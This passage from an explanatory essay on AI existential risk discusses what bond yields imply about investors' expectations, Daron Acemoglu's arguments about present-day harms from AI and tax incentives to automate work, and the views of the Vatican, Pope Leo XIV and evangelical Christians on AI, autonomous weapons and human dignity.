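The direction of the effect is also open to dispute. People might save more if they expect AI to take their jobs, if they think the returns from AI will go to shareholders, or if they think money will buy much better things in 2040, such as an extra 50 years of life. If enough people did so, interest rates would fall.

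In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi report that after companies released major AI models in 2023 and 2024, long-term bond yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to see explosive growth or extinction as less likely. It could also mean that the model leaves out worried savers. The sample included few releases, and many other things affect bond prices in any given week.

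The interest-rate argument is strongest against people who expect extinction soon. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about seven percentage points to interest rates, which would be an obvious rise. A 5% chance spread evenly over 75 years would add less than a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from the effects of government debt and central banks. Low interest rates are therefore evidence that investors don't share Yudkowsky's view, but not evidence about whether they share the typical AI researcher's view.

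### Acemoglu's case for the present

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, signed the letter of March 2023. But in *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024) he argues that the people who control AI are a likelier source of harm than malevolent machines, and that worrying about the machines draws attention away from those people. His earlier essay *Harms of AI* (2021) lists such harms: companies using personal data to manipulate customers, employers automating work in ways that hold down wages, and online platforms damaging democratic debate.

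He doesn't think any of this is inevitable. Companies choose whether to build AI that replaces workers or AI that helps them, and governments influence that choice. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, and equipment and software at about 5%. An employer could therefore save money by replacing a person with a machine that was no better at the job. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, but a legislature could reduce this incentive next year by changing the tax rates.

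Acemoglu also expected the technology to matter less than its makers say. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated that companies would profitably automate about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, saving about 14% of the cost of each:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is a productivity gain of about two-thirds of one per cent over a decade. The estimate relies on savings measured in early experiments with chatbots, before AI agents could work for hours without help, so it now looks low. If it is, he has less reason to be calm about superintelligence and more reason to worry about wages.

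Jones and Acemoglu disagree less than they seem to, because Jones asks how much removing a danger would be worth and Acemoglu asks which problems a government knows how to fix. A finance minister could accept both arguments, change the tax code now and fund safety research.

### What religious leaders have said

The Vatican's main document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, which Pope Francis approved, came out on 28 January 2025. It discusses existential risk mainly in connection with war. It warns that machines that can kill precisely by themselves are only a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports some AI researchers' fear that such weapons could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and treats that danger as serious.

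Unlike Bostrom's route to extinction, this one requires neither a superintelligence nor machines with goals of their own, because armies would have given the machines weapons and permission to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, so their reassurances don't cover this case.

Most of *Antiqua et Nova* is about human nature. It argues that human intelligence involves a body, relationships and a search for truth, and that software which performs tasks well doesn't have it. It also says that a person's worth comes from God and doesn't depend on skill or achievement. It warns that AI can strip workers of their skills and subject them to automated surveillance, and says it is idolatry to look to a machine for what people should seek from God.

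A system could lack everything the Vatican means by intelligence and still break into a power grid, so the Vatican's view doesn't make AI less dangerous. But it does address a fear that the economists' models can't capture, which is that people would lose their worth if machines one day did every job better. The Vatican's theory would still give a reason to value people in that case, while a theory that ties human worth to usefulness would not.

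On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the first industrial revolution in his 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. He said AI brings new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he condemned the growing habit of leaving life-and-death decisions in war to machines, partly because it lets leaders avoid responsibility for them. The Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti went further by signing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

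American evangelicals with similar beliefs have drawn opposite lessons about AI. In 2019, the Southern Baptists' public policy arm published a statement of principles that accepts that AI will far surpass many human abilities, but tells Christians not to fear any technology, because God is "sovereign over history". Someone who takes that to mean God won't allow humanity to die out can reject the extinction argument on grounds that no experiment could disprove. The same belief offers little reassurance about disasters short of extinction, since believers have lived through plagues and world wars.

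In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted America to lead in AI that cures diseases, but not to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

Leaders of different religions have so far agreed on milder principles. In July 2024, leaders from eleven religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, met in Hiroshima to support the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed text from 2020 that asks for AI to be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. The text doesn't mention extinction, though the organisers presumably chose Hiroshima because of the atomic bombing.

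Religious leaders don't offer probabilities, but some hold views that would change which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe. By Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions, the right kind of machines could replace humans without one. The Southern Baptist statement says God made people in his image and denies that AI could ever have the same worth, and *Antiqua et Nova* similarly reserves that dignity for human beings. Anyone who agrees with them has to count a future with flourishing machines and no people as an existential catastrophe.
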